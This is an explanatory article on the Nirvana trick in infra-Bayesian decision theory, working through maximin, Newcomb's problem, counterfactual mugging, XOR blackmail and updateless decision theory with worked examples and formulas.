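# The Nirvana trick: an imagined best outcome in the theory of learning agents

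## What is the Nirvana trick, and what problem was it made for?

The Nirvana trick comes from infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of agents that learn and make decisions in worlds too complicated for them to model exactly. In this theory, an agent can describe a world that reacts to its plans as a set of simpler worlds, each with a fixed guess about what the agent will do. The agent judges every plan by the worst world in the set. The trick adds an imaginary outcome of infinite or maximal reward, called Nirvana, that follows whenever the agent acts contrary to the guess. A world with a wrong guess should then never be the worst one, so the agent can plan as though the guess will be right.

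Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism as part of Kosoy's research programme on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry on the mathematics wiki nLab describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning in the nonrealizable setting, based on imprecise probability. The trick makes little sense unless the reader knows those three technical terms.

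### Policies, environments and regret

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that repeatedly act and receive observations, often without end. A *history* is the record of actions and observations up to some point. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation, given the history and the latest action. Nothing else about the agent affects this probability. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history.

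Observations bring rewards, and an endless stream of rewards needs some weighting before anyone can compare it with another. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, between 0 and 1, the discounted utility of the stream is

$$U=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. The first ten steps carry about 65% of the weight at $\gamma=0.9$ but only about 1% at $\gamma=0.999$, where the total depends almost entirely on later rewards.

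*Regret* is the expected utility of the best policy for an environment minus the expected utility of the agent's policy. Suppose a machine has two levers, where the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. The best policy is to always pull the right lever, which has value 0.9. An agent that spends its first ten pulls on the left lever and every later pull on the right lever has regret $0.4\,(1-\gamma^{10})$, which is 0.26 at $\gamma=0.9$, 0.038 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.004 at $\gamma=0.999$. An agent that always pulls the left lever has regret 0.4 at every $\gamma$.

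So letting $\gamma$ tend to 1 separates the reward an agent loses temporarily while learning from the reward it loses permanently if it never learns. A class of environments is called *learnable* if some family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, has regret that tends to zero on every environment in the class. Even a class of two environments can fail to be learnable. Suppose that in one world going left on the first move brings reward 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever, and that in the other world the rewards are reversed. The agent finds out which world it is in only after the first move, when it can no longer use the information. If it goes left with probability $p$, its regret is $1-p$ in one world and $p$ in the other, so in at least one of them its regret is at least one half, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

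### A learner smaller than its world

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the environment, and revises these probabilities as observations come in. If the prior gives the true environment positive probability, then by a classical theorem on the merging of opinions, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the path it follows. The assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses is called *realizability*.

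A learner whose hypothesis class doesn't contain the true pattern may do fine or very badly. For example, a learner might assume that a coin has an unknown but constant bias and predict by Laplace's rule, which says that after $h$ heads in $N$ flips, the next flip is heads with probability $(h+1)/(N+2)$. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles near one half, which is wrong but tolerable. But if the runs double in length, the sequence goes: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After those fifteen flips, the learner gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 65%, and the next sixteen flips are all heads. The same thing happens at the end of every run, and the learner takes longer to correct each time. More data doesn't help, because no hypothesis in the learner's class describes this pattern.

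Kosoy thinks that an agent in the real world is always in this position. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP, she argued that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each one must be computationally simpler than the agent, but a world that contains the agent is at least as complex as the agent. Self-reference is also a problem. An agent that hears an exact prediction of its next action may do the opposite, so it can't contain a fully accurate model of itself.

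Learning is hard because of the size of the whole hypothesis class, and one can construct examples in which a learner identifies the right hypothesis without being able to compute everything it implies. But it would be surprising if anyone could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

### Sets of environments, maximin and Murphy

Kosoy and Appel respond by no longer requiring hypotheses to be exact. Suppose the world is an infinite sequence of bits, and the agent suspects that every odd-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the others. It can express this as the set of all probability distributions in which the odd bits are certain to be 0. The even bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce, and the agent can still use what it knows about the odd ones.

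Filan asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't put a probability distribution over the set and carry on as a Bayesian. Kosoy answered that averaging over the set gives back a single distribution, so the agent would make definite predictions about the even bits too. And since the agent can only compute with fairly simple distributions, it would in effect give probability one to the whole world being simple, which is likely to cause trouble if the world isn't.

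Sets of probabilities, and their use in decisions, predate infra-Bayesianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* says that such models have a long history, and Kosoy told Filan that she took the idea from the field of imprecise probability. She and Appel claim that their main new contribution is the connection to reinforcement learning, along with some generalisations of the sets.

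An agent with a set of environments and no probabilities within it (economists call this Knightian uncertainty) can't compute an average, so it needs some other rule for choosing. Infra-Bayesianism uses *maximin*: choose the policy whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. For a set $B$ of environments, the agent picks the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{e\in B}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[U].$$

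Kosoy and Appel call the minimum in this formula *Murphy*, after Murphy's law. It is convenient to talk as if Murphy looks at the agent's policy and then picks the environment that is worst for it. But Murphy is not an opponent in the world that the agent could outwit or starve of resources, and people who reason as if it were tend to confuse themselves.

Kosoy's agent plans for the worst case because doing so gives a guarantee. If the true environment belongs to one of the agent's sets, and the collection of sets is learnable, then as $\gamma$ tends to 1 the agent gets at least the worst-case utility of the best policy for that set. Planning for the best case gives no comparable guarantee.

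This may sound like a recipe for paranoia. An agent that assumes the worst about everything would spend its life preparing for meteor strikes. But the agent applies maximin only inside each hypothesis, and it has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses. If hypothesis $i$ is the set $B_i$ and has prior probability $\zeta_i$, the agent values a policy at

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i \zeta_i\,\min_{e\in B_i}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[U].$$

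Suppose 5% of the prior goes to the hypothesis that anything might happen. The worst case under that hypothesis is utility 0 for every policy, so the hypothesis adds 0 to every $V(\pi)$ and has no influence on the choice. A hypothesis matters only if the agent's policy affects its worst case. Suppose a precaution would raise the worst case from 0 to 0.5 under a disaster hypothesis with prior 5%, but lower it by 0.2 under an ordinary hypothesis with prior 95%. The expected gain is 0.025 and the expected loss is 0.19, so the agent doesn't take the precaution. It would if the loss under the ordinary hypothesis were only 0.01.

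The machine with two levers shows why it matters whether uncertainty goes inside a set or into the prior. Let the left lever pay with probability 0.5 as before, and let the right lever pay with probability either 0.9 or 0.3. If both possibilities sit inside one set, the maximin agent pulls the left lever forever, because this guarantees 0.5 and any policy that tries the right lever does worse if that lever pays with probability 0.3. If each possibility is a separate hypothesis with prior one half, the agent does better to test the right lever for a while and then keep whichever lever is better, which is worth close to 0.7 when $\gamma$ is near 1. Uncertainty that the agent can resolve by learning should therefore go into the prior, since maximin is meant for what the agent has no hope of learning.

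### Worlds that respond to the whole policy

The most important nonrealizable world for the Nirvana trick is one that contains a predictor. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and made famous by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds \$1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Beforehand, a very reliable predictor, often called "Omega", has put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

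Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes brings \$1,000 more. Yet if Omega is always right, agents who take one box leave with \$1,000,000 and agents who take both leave with \$1,000. If Omega makes a mistake, an agent who takes both boxes gets \$1,001,000 and an agent who takes one gets nothing.

Omega is far-fetched, but milder versions are common. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of self-driving cars whose driving style human drivers learn to anticipate and recommendation systems whose users adapt to the system's known habits. In both cases, people respond to what the system would do as well as to what it has done. Kosoy regards all of this as a special case of nonrealizability, because if something in the world can predict the agent exactly, the agent can't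 also predict that thing exactly, so the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses.

There is a more specific difficulty too, and it concerns what kind of mathematical object a predictor is. An environment, in the sense defined earlier, is a function

$$(\text{history},\ \text{action})\ \longmapsto\ \text{probabilities of the next observation}.$$

A world with a predictor in it is a function

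$$(\text{policy},\ \text{history},\ \text{action})\ \longmapsto\ \text{probabilities of the next observation}.$$

This is a *policy-dependent environment*. It takes the agent's policy as an input, which an ordinary environment does not. In Newcomb's problem we can mostly ignore this difference, because the agent finds out what was in the opaque box only after it has acted. An ordinary environment that pays \$1,000,000 after "one box" and \$1,000 after "both" therefore reproduces the payoffs of a perfect Omega.

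That shortcut stops working in counterfactual mugging, which Kosoy also described to Filan. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it pays the agent \$1,000,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the \$100 on heads. An agent whose policy is to pay expects to gain \$499,950, and one whose policy is to refuse expects nothing. When the coin lands tails, the prize depends on what the agent's policy would have been on heads, which never happened. Neither the actual history nor the latest action contains that information, so no ordinary environment can match both agents' results.

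Standard learning algorithms have trouble with such worlds. According to Aryal and colleagues, Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that agents that learn a value for each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies. Roughly, a policy is ratifiable if its actions look best once the world has adjusted to it. The best policy overall may not be ratifiable, in which case the agent never settles on it.

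Maximin offers a way around the missing input. The agent's policy affects which environment in a set is worst, because the formula takes the minimum after the choice of $\pi$, even though no single environment depends on the policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore take a policy-dependent environment and fill its policy input with one fixed guess, which yields an ordinary environment. They do this for every deterministic policy (one that involves no randomness), and Murphy's choice among the resulting environments replaces Omega's prediction. Murphy still needs a reason to guess correctly, since an agent that takes only the opaque box could otherwise find it empty. Nirvana supplies that reason by making a wrong guess lead to the best possible outcome for the agent.

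### Where the trick came from

Kosoy had sketched the idea before infra-Bayesianism had its name, when she called such hypotheses "incomplete models". She proposed replacing each of Omega's predictions with a guess by Murphy, and giving the agent an infinite or sufficiently large reward if the guess turns out false. In 2020, in the post that opened their series on infra-Bayesianism, she and Appel listed three requirements for a theory of maximin over sets of environments. First, it needed a sensible way to update a set on new observations, so that the agent's later choices agree with its original plan. Second, any two hypotheses that the theory counts as different had to differ in some way that matters. Third, it had to be able to formalise the Nirvana trick, so that problems in which outcomes depend on what the agent *would* do could be expressed using environments that respond only to what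 it does.

Kosoy and Appel introduced the trick to encode a world with a predictor as a set of ordinary environments. Ordinary regret compares policies within a fixed environment, and infra-Bayesianism extends the comparison to sets of environments by using worst-case values. The encoding therefore allows regret to be defined for a world with a predictor, and one can ask whether an agent that meets the predictor repeatedly will learn to do well.

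Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend starting with their 2020 series, because its notation is obsolete and they did not write it for teaching, though it contains results that appear nowhere else. They now recommend that newcomers read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which builds up from ordinary reinforcement learning in five parts. The last part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, covers Newcomb's problem in full, with an agent that faces the problem repeatedly and has to learn how to respond.

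## How does the trick turn a predictor into a set of ordinary environments?

Kosoy and Appel start from a policy-dependent environment $\nu(\pi,h,a)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $h$ the history so far and $a$ the latest action. For each deterministic policy $\rho$, they fix the first argument at $\rho$, which leaves $\nu(\rho,h,a)$, a function of the history and the action only. This is an ordinary environment in which Omega treats the agent as someone who follows $\rho$, whatever the agent really does. The policy $\rho$ is called the *hard-coded policy* of that environment.

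Next comes the rule about wrong guesses. As long as the agent does what $\rho$ prescribes, observations come from $\nu$ as before. The first time it does anything else, the next observation is Nirvana, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward:

$$e_\rho(h,a)=\begin{cases}\nu(\rho,h,a) & \text{if } a=\rho(h),\\[2pt] \text{Nirvana} & \text{if } a\neq\rho(h).\end{cases}$$

Because $\rho$ is now a fixed part of the environment, the history and the latest action are enough to check whether the guess was wrong, so $e_\rho$ is still an ordinary environment. Constructing one for every deterministic policy $\rho$ gives a set $B=\{e_\rho\}$, and the agent applies maximin to $B$ as it would to any other hypothesis.

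Kosoy described the same construction from the agent's side on AXRP (2021). Since an ordinary environment can't express "Omega will predict what I do", the agent assumes that Omega may predict anything, and that a prediction leads to infinite utility if the agent's action proves it false. If Omega predicts as well as the problem assumes, its predictions are never false, so nothing the agent observes can be evidence against its belief that a false prediction would lead to infinite utility.

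The trick rewards the agent for a wrong guess because Murphy minimises the agent's reward and so avoids guessing wrong. If a wrong guess led to an infinite loss instead, Murphy would guess wrong against every policy, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. An agent that planned for the best case would need an imaginary hell in place of Nirvana.

### Newcomb's problem as a table

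In Newcomb's problem the agent has two deterministic policies, so the set has two environments. In one of them Omega expects the agent to take one box and has filled the opaque box. In the other it expects the agent to take both and has left the opaque box empty. Without the Nirvana rule, the payoffs are:

| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: one box | Hard-coded: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
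| One box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 | \$0 |
| Both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

Maximin takes both boxes. Nothing connects Murphy's guess to the agent's policy, so Murphy leaves the opaque box empty in either case and the agent settles for \$1,000. The Nirvana rule changes the two cells in which the guess is wrong:

| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: one box | Hard-coded: both boxes | Worst case |
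|---|---|---|---|
| One box | \$1,000,000 | ∞ | \$1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | ∞ | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

Now a maximin agent takes one box. An infinite entry can't be the minimum of a row that also has a finite one, so Murphy guesses correctly in both rows. The agent therefore compares \$1,000,000 with \$1,000, the amounts that one-boxers and two-boxers get from a perfect Omega.

Omega doesn't have to be perfect. It bases its decision on the hard-coded policy, and $\nu$ can allow for errors in that decision. Suppose Omega gets it right 99% of the time. If the hard-coded policy is to take one box, an agent that does so finds the million with probability 0.99, so its expected payoff is \$990,000. If the hard-coded policy is to take both, an agent that does so gets \$1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million, for an expected payoff of \$11,000. A one-boxer that finds the box empty gets nothing rather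 than going to Nirvana, because it did what the hard-coded policy prescribes. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as Omega's accuracy is above 50.05%.

The set of environments grows quickly with the number of rounds, because each hard-coded policy has to cover all of them. Even if we count only policies that ignore the past, ten rounds of Newcomb's problem give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ environments. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* keeps this manageable by storing a guess about a single round in a hidden state of the world. Murphy may choose a new guess at the start of each round, and an action that differs from the current guess leads to a formal contradiction, which serves as Nirvana. Murphy's best choice in every round is still the correct guess, so the comparison between taking one box and taking two has the same result for any number of rounds.

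### Guesses that the agent only sometimes tests

A wrong guess is always revealed in Newcomb's problem, because the agent always has to choose, but only half the time in counterfactual mugging, because Omega asks for the \$100 on heads and awards the \$1,000,000 on tails. Without Nirvana, an agent that pays expects \$499,950 if Murphy hard-codes "pay" and loses \$50 on average if Murphy hard-codes "refuse". An agent that refuses expects \$500,000 in the first case and \$0 in the second. The worst case is –\$50 for paying and \$0 for refusing, so a maximin agent refuses.

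With Nirvana, suppose the agent's policy is to pay and Murphy hard-codes "refuse". If the coin lands tails, the agent gets nothing and never learns that the guess was wrong. If it lands heads, the agent pays, which contradicts the guess and leads to Nirvana. Half of infinity is still infinity, so Murphy can't afford this environment. The same happens to an agent that refuses when Murphy has hard-coded "pay". The correct guesses are worth \$499,950 and \$0, and the agent pays. More generally, any positive probability of Nirvana makes the expected utility infinite, so Murphy only ever chooses among environments that give the agent's policy no chance of reaching it:

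$$\min_{e\in B}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[U]\;=\;\min_{\substack{e\in B\\ P_{\pi,e}(\text{Nirvana})=0}}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[U].$$

A sceptic could say that the Nirvana trick is a roundabout version of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. That theory also recommends taking one box, because doing so is good evidence that the box is full. On this view, Nirvana only disguises the assumption that Omega's mistakes have probability zero.

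But the two approaches lead to different choices in counterfactual mugging, where an evidential reasoner who has already seen heads keeps the \$100. They also lead to different choices in XOR blackmail, which *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* works through. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost \$1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, may send a letter demanding \$1,000. In it, the blackmailer claims that either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if this claim is true.

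An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But a policy of paying affects only whether the agent gets a letter, not whether the house has termites. An agent that always pays gets a letter whenever there are no termites, so it loses \$1,000 with probability 0.99 and \$1,000,000 with probability 0.01, an expected loss of \$10,990. An agent that always refuses gets a letter only when there are termites, and its expected loss is \$10,000.

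The Nirvana construction gives the same two numbers. If Murphy hard-codes "refuse" against an agent that pays, the letter arrives with probability 0.01, and the agent reaches Nirvana by paying. If Murphy hard-codes "pay" against an agent that refuses, the letter arrives with probability 0.99, and the agent reaches Nirvana by refusing. Murphy therefore guesses correctly, and the agent refuses. A 1% chance of exposing a wrong guess is enough because Nirvana has infinite reward. A finite reward might be too small to make up for such a low probability.

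### Why the agent doesn't chase Nirvana

An agent that believes in an infinite reward would drop everything else to pursue it if it had a policy that reached Nirvana in every environment of the set. It has no such policy in the Newcomb table, because whichever policy it adopts, one of the environments has that policy hard-coded, and there the agent never acts against the guess.

Kosoy and Appel require this of every hypothesis and call the requirement *Nirvana-free nonemptiness*. Whatever the agent's policy is, Murphy must have at least one choice that gives the agent no chance of Nirvana. The construction meets the requirement as long as every policy available to the agent has its own environment in the set.

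Suppose someone writes the set for Newcomb's problem by hand and leaves out the environment in which Omega expects the agent to take both boxes, perhaps because they are sure that the agent will take one. The table loses a column:

| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: one box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One box | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | ∞ | ∞ |

The agent now takes both boxes and expects an infinite reward. The real Omega has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets \$1,000.

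The damage would also extend to the agent's other hypotheses, because the agent adds up the worst cases of all its hypotheses. If one faulty hypothesis with a prior of one in a billion predicts Nirvana for some policy, that policy has infinite value whatever the other hypotheses predict. If a second faulty hypothesis predicts Nirvana for a different policy, both policies have infinite value and the agent can't compare them.

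### Why the agent can't toss its own coin

Every policy so far has been deterministic, and in the infinite version of the trick it must be. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability $p$, where $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1. If Murphy hard-codes "one box", the agent takes both boxes with probability $1-p$ and reaches Nirvana. If Murphy hard-codes "both boxes", the agent takes one box with probability $p$ and reaches Nirvana. Murphy can't rule out Nirvana, so the expected utility is infinite either way, and the agent prefers any random mixture to a certain \$1,000,000. Against the real Omega, a mixture would do worse than always taking one box.

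Other problems have the same difficulty whenever the agent randomises at a point it may reach. A deterministic policy prescribes a single action there, so whichever policy is hard-coded, the agent has some chance of contradicting it by taking a different action.

Hard-coding random policies as well, the obvious repair, stops the trick from working. No single action contradicts the guess "one box with probability 0.001", because both actions are possible under it. Suppose Omega responds to this guess by filling the opaque box with probability 0.001. An agent that always takes one box then expects only \$1,000, with no chance of Nirvana, and Murphy can push that expectation arbitrarily close to zero by hard-coding smaller probabilities. An agent that always takes both boxes still gets at least \$1,000, so maximin takes both boxes, just as it did without Nirvana.

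Kosoy and Appel solve this by moving the randomness out of the agent and into the environment. The agent deterministically chooses an input to a random number generator, which belongs to the environment and returns some bits as an observation. The agent's policy specifies one action for each possible result. Murphy can hard-code the whole policy, including "toss the coin, then do this on heads and that on tails", and the agent never contradicts it by following the coin.

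This also lets the agent consider that its source of randomness might be bad. A policy with built-in probabilities assumes random bits that nothing else in the world can read or tamper with. Some agents have no such bits. Kosoy and Appel give the example of a nanobot too small to carry a good generator, which has to use a fast but insecure one. A strong magnet nearby could also bias a generator towards zeros.

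This matters in the Death in Damascus problem. A man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, and he can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts which city he will be in and waits for him there. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. Staying and fleeing are both worth 0, because Murphy has to guess each of these policies correctly. Now suppose the man can buy a coin for 0.1 and let the toss decide. If Death can foresee that he will toss it but not how it will land, the man survives half the time and the policy is worth 0.4, so he buys the coin. If Death can also foresee the result, the coin is useless and he shouldn't buy it. The agent can represent either kind of coin as part of its hypothesis.

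One can also avoid the restriction by keeping the policy slot. Aryal and colleagues' program passes the agent's actual policy to the environment at every step, together with its action, so it needs neither guesses nor Nirvana, and the agent can randomise. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds \$1 and the opaque box holds \$10 or nothing. The agent compares a range of probabilities for taking only the opaque box. It chooses to always do so when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and to always take both boxes when it is below. They report that the same method finds the best policy in Death in Damascus.

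They give up the translation into ordinary environments. Their agent also knows all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn in these problems.

### Updateless decisions

In each of these examples, the agent chose the policy that looked best before anything had happened, and kept to it even after seeing heads or receiving the letter. An agent following *updateless decision theory* (UDT) chooses this way. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility, as judged in advance, and follows it whatever it observes. Kosoy and Appel wanted infra-Bayesianism to reproduce UDT, and in their 2020 series they proved a theorem, Maximin UDT, that gives the conditions under which it does.

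The theorem concerns *belief functions*, which drop the environments altogether. A belief function $\Theta$ assigns to each policy $\pi$ the set of outcome distributions that Murphy may choose from if the agent adopts $\pi$. (The distributions can carry weights, and there can be constants added to their values, which the theory needs for updating.) Take a set $S$ of policy-dependent environments. For each $\nu$ in $S$, put the agent's *own* policy into the policy slot and record how likely each outcome is. The results for all $\nu$ in $S$, after some mathematical tidying, make up $\Theta(\pi)$. Then for every utility function $U$,

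$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{\nu\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\nu(\pi,\cdot,\cdot)}[U]\;=\;\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[U],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[U]$ is the worst-case value over $\Theta(\pi)$. On the left is an agent that knows it faces one of the policy-dependent environments in $S$ and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. If $S$ has only one member, this is exactly UDT. On the right is an infra-Bayesian agent with the hypothesis $\Theta$. The two agents have the same best policies.

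This is less surprising than it looks, because $\Theta$ encodes the predictor's access to the policy from the start. The tidying, which adds mixtures and limits and rescales the result, did need a proof that it is harmless. Kosoy and Appel showed that it changes every policy's value by the same scale and shift, which preserves the ranking of policies.

The encoding in the theorem contains no guesses and no Nirvana, so the theorem doesn't prove that the set of environments $e_\rho$ leads to UDT's choices. Proving that requires a further result, which converts a belief function into a set of ordinary environments by adding Nirvana. That result doesn't cover predictors that the agent can never prove wrong. The theorem also assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis, and doesn't establish whether the agent could learn it.

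The theorem's one substantial condition limits how much the agent's distant future may affect the present. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there must be a time $n$ such that switching between two policies that agree up to time $n$ changes the present probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$ in every environment in $S$.

Kosoy and Appel illustrate this kind of limit with two versions of repeated Newcomb's problem. In the first, Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. This version meets the condition, since a change of plan for round 1,000,000 makes no difference until about round 999,900. In the second, Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will *always* take one box. The condition then fails, because a change of plan for round 1,000,000, or for any later round, empties the box now. Omega may examine the agent's entire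 policy as long as the agent's plans for the far future have little influence on what Omega does now.

The time $n$ also has to be the same for the whole set. Suppose $S$ contains one Omega that looks 1 round ahead, another that looks 2 rounds ahead, and so on without end. Each is acceptable individually, but no single $n$ works for all of them. A finite set can't have this problem, because the largest $n$ that any member needs works for every member.

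Without some such limit, there may be no best policy. Suppose Omega makes a single payment at the start of the game. It pays $1-1/n$ if it predicts that the agent will first take both boxes in round $n$, and nothing if it predicts that the agent never will. Waiting until round 10 earns 0.9, and waiting until round 100 earns 0.99. Every policy that eventually takes both boxes is worse than one that waits a round longer, but the policy that waits forever earns nothing. The condition rules out games like this, but it also rules out some that have an obvious solution. For example, against the Omega that demands one-boxing forever, the best policy is to take one box forever.

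## How good does the imagined outcome have to be?

With infinite reward, Murphy avoids every environment in which the agent has any chance of Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel also considered a version in which Nirvana gives only the ordinary maximum, a reward of 1 at every step forever. Brittany Gelb's version has no reward for Nirvana, and a false prediction instead makes some of the probability disappear. All three versions lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem, but they can lead to different choices when the agent is unlikely to get a chance to prove a prediction wrong.

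### When a reward of 1 is enough

Let utility run from 0 to 1, as before. A reward of 1 at every step from step $t$ onwards is worth

$$(1-\gamma)\left(\gamma^{t}+\gamma^{t+1}+\gamma^{t+2}+\dots\right)=\gamma^{t},$$

so Nirvana is worth 1 if it comes immediately and less if it comes later.

Suppose Murphy hard-codes a wrong guess. With probability $p$ the agent contradicts the guess at step $t$, having earned nothing until then. Otherwise it never gets the chance, and ends up with utility $W$. If Murphy had guessed correctly, the agent would have got $V$. Murphy wants the agent's utility to be low, so a wrong guess brings no advantage when

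$$(1-p)\,W+p\,\gamma^{t}\;\ge\;V.$$

In Newcomb's problem the agent contradicts a wrong guess immediately and with certainty, so $p=1$ and $t=0$. The left side is then 1, and $V$ can't be higher than that, so a reward of 1 works as well as an infinite one.

For a case where it doesn't, take counterfactual mugging with a heavily biased coin. Omega asks for \$100 with probability 0.01. The rest of the time it pays \$9,900, provided it predicts that the agent would have handed over the \$100. Put losing \$100 at utility 0 and winning \$9,900 at utility 1, so that getting nothing has utility 0.01. An agent that would pay gets $V=0.99$ if Murphy guesses correctly. If Murphy hard-codes "refuse", the agent gets nothing 99% of the time ($W=0.01$) and reaches Nirvana in the remaining 1%. With $t=0$, the left side is

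$$0.99\times 0.01+0.01\times 1=0.0199,$$

which is far below 0.99, so Murphy guesses wrong. Infinite reward would have prevented this, as it does for any $p$ above 0.

The agent still pays in this example, because refusing is worth only 0.01. But it values paying at 0.0199, which corresponds to \$99, although the policy earns \$9,800 on average. If Omega also offered the agent \$100 to walk away at the start, the agent would take it.

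Murphy's temptation depends on how much harm a wrong guess does. When $\gamma^t$ is larger than $W$, we can rearrange the condition to

$$p\;\ge\;\frac{V-W}{\gamma^{t}-W}.$$

In the biased mugging, the agent would need about a 99% chance of exposing the guess. If a wrong guess only lowered the agent's utility from 0.5 to 0.4, a chance of about 17% would be enough.

Delay is a smaller problem for a patient agent. If $V=0.99$ and the agent is certain to expose the guess eventually, it can do so up to 10 steps late at $\gamma=0.999$ and up to 100 steps late at $\gamma=0.9999$. No discount factor makes up for a low $p$, but repeating the problem can help by giving the agent more chances to contradict Murphy. If $p$ is exactly 0, as in one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, even infinite reward has no effect.

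### What infinite reward costs

Kosoy and Appel consider the finite version mathematically cleaner and closer to learning theory. But they used infinite reward in their 2020 series because they wanted to reproduce UDT, and the finite version covers fewer problems. It fails when a prediction is about a situation that is very unlikely or too far in the future. However, infinite reward required special rules in at least three parts of the theory.

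One of these parts is the weighted distributions that make up a belief function. Aryal and colleagues call such an object an *a-measure*, short for affine measure, and write it as a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$. Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is a constant. The value of a utility function $f$ is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]+b.$$

The full theory also allows signed measures, which can give some histories negative weight. Kosoy and Appel use them to put hypotheses into a standard form. Two sets should count as the same hypothesis if they give the same worst-case value for every utility function, so Kosoy and Appel add to each set every point, including signed measures, that leaves these values unchanged.

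Negative weight is harmless while utilities are at most 1, because the constant $b$ has to be large enough to offset it. But a weight of –0.001 on a history that ends in Nirvana contributes minus infinity. Murphy would choose that point, and the agent would value its policy at minus infinity. Kosoy and Appel therefore forbid negative weight on Nirvana and add signed points only to the part of each set that contains no Nirvana.

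Infinite Nirvana also complicates priors. An agent forms its prior by mixing hypotheses according to their weights. If the hypotheses contain infinite Nirvana, the mixture can violate one of the conditions for being a hypothesis built from ordinary environments. Kosoy and Appel therefore remove Nirvana from each hypothesis, mix what is left, and then put Nirvana back. Removing it doesn't change any policy's value, since Murphy never chooses a distribution that includes Nirvana. They expected that giving Nirvana a reward of 1 would make these extra steps unnecessary.

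Updating on observations causes the third complication. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of what its policy would have earned on histories that it now knows didn't happen, because otherwise it might abandon its original plan. In Aryal and colleagues' notation, the update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(1-L)\,g]\big),$$

followed by a rescaling. The function $L$ is 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and $g$ is the agent's utility function. So the update keeps the part of the distribution that fits and turns the rest into a constant.

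Suppose the mugging uses a fair coin and the same amounts of money, and the coin has landed heads. In the environment with "pay" hard-coded, the prize on tails contributes $0.5\times 1=0.5$ to the constant, and paying now adds 0, for a total of 0.5. In the environment with "refuse" hard-coded, the constant is $0.5\times 0.01=0.005$, and refusing adds another 0.005, for a total of 0.01. Each action leads to Nirvana in the other environment, so the agent compares 0.5 with 0.01 and pays, as it planned to before the toss.

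Now suppose the history that didn't happen leads to Nirvana. In XOR blackmail, say the agent's policy is to refuse and Murphy hard-codes "pay". The letter arrives with probability 0.99, and the agent would reach Nirvana by refusing. If no letter arrives, the update adds 0.99 times infinity to $b$, so the agent's values are infinite from then on, whatever it does. Before each update, Kosoy and Appel therefore discard every measure that gives Nirvana positive probability on a history the observation rules out. If Nirvana's reward were 1 instead of infinity, the update would add only 0.99.

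They later attributed much of this trouble to combining an infinite Nirvana with utility functions that only range from 0 to 1, which forced them to treat Nirvana as a special kind of event throughout. Infinite reward fits a theory with unbounded utilities, but if utilities stop at 1, the natural value for Nirvana is 1.

A finite reward also limits the damage from a badly written hypothesis. If a hypothesis with a prior of one in a billion wrongly predicts Nirvana, it can add at most one billionth to a policy's value.

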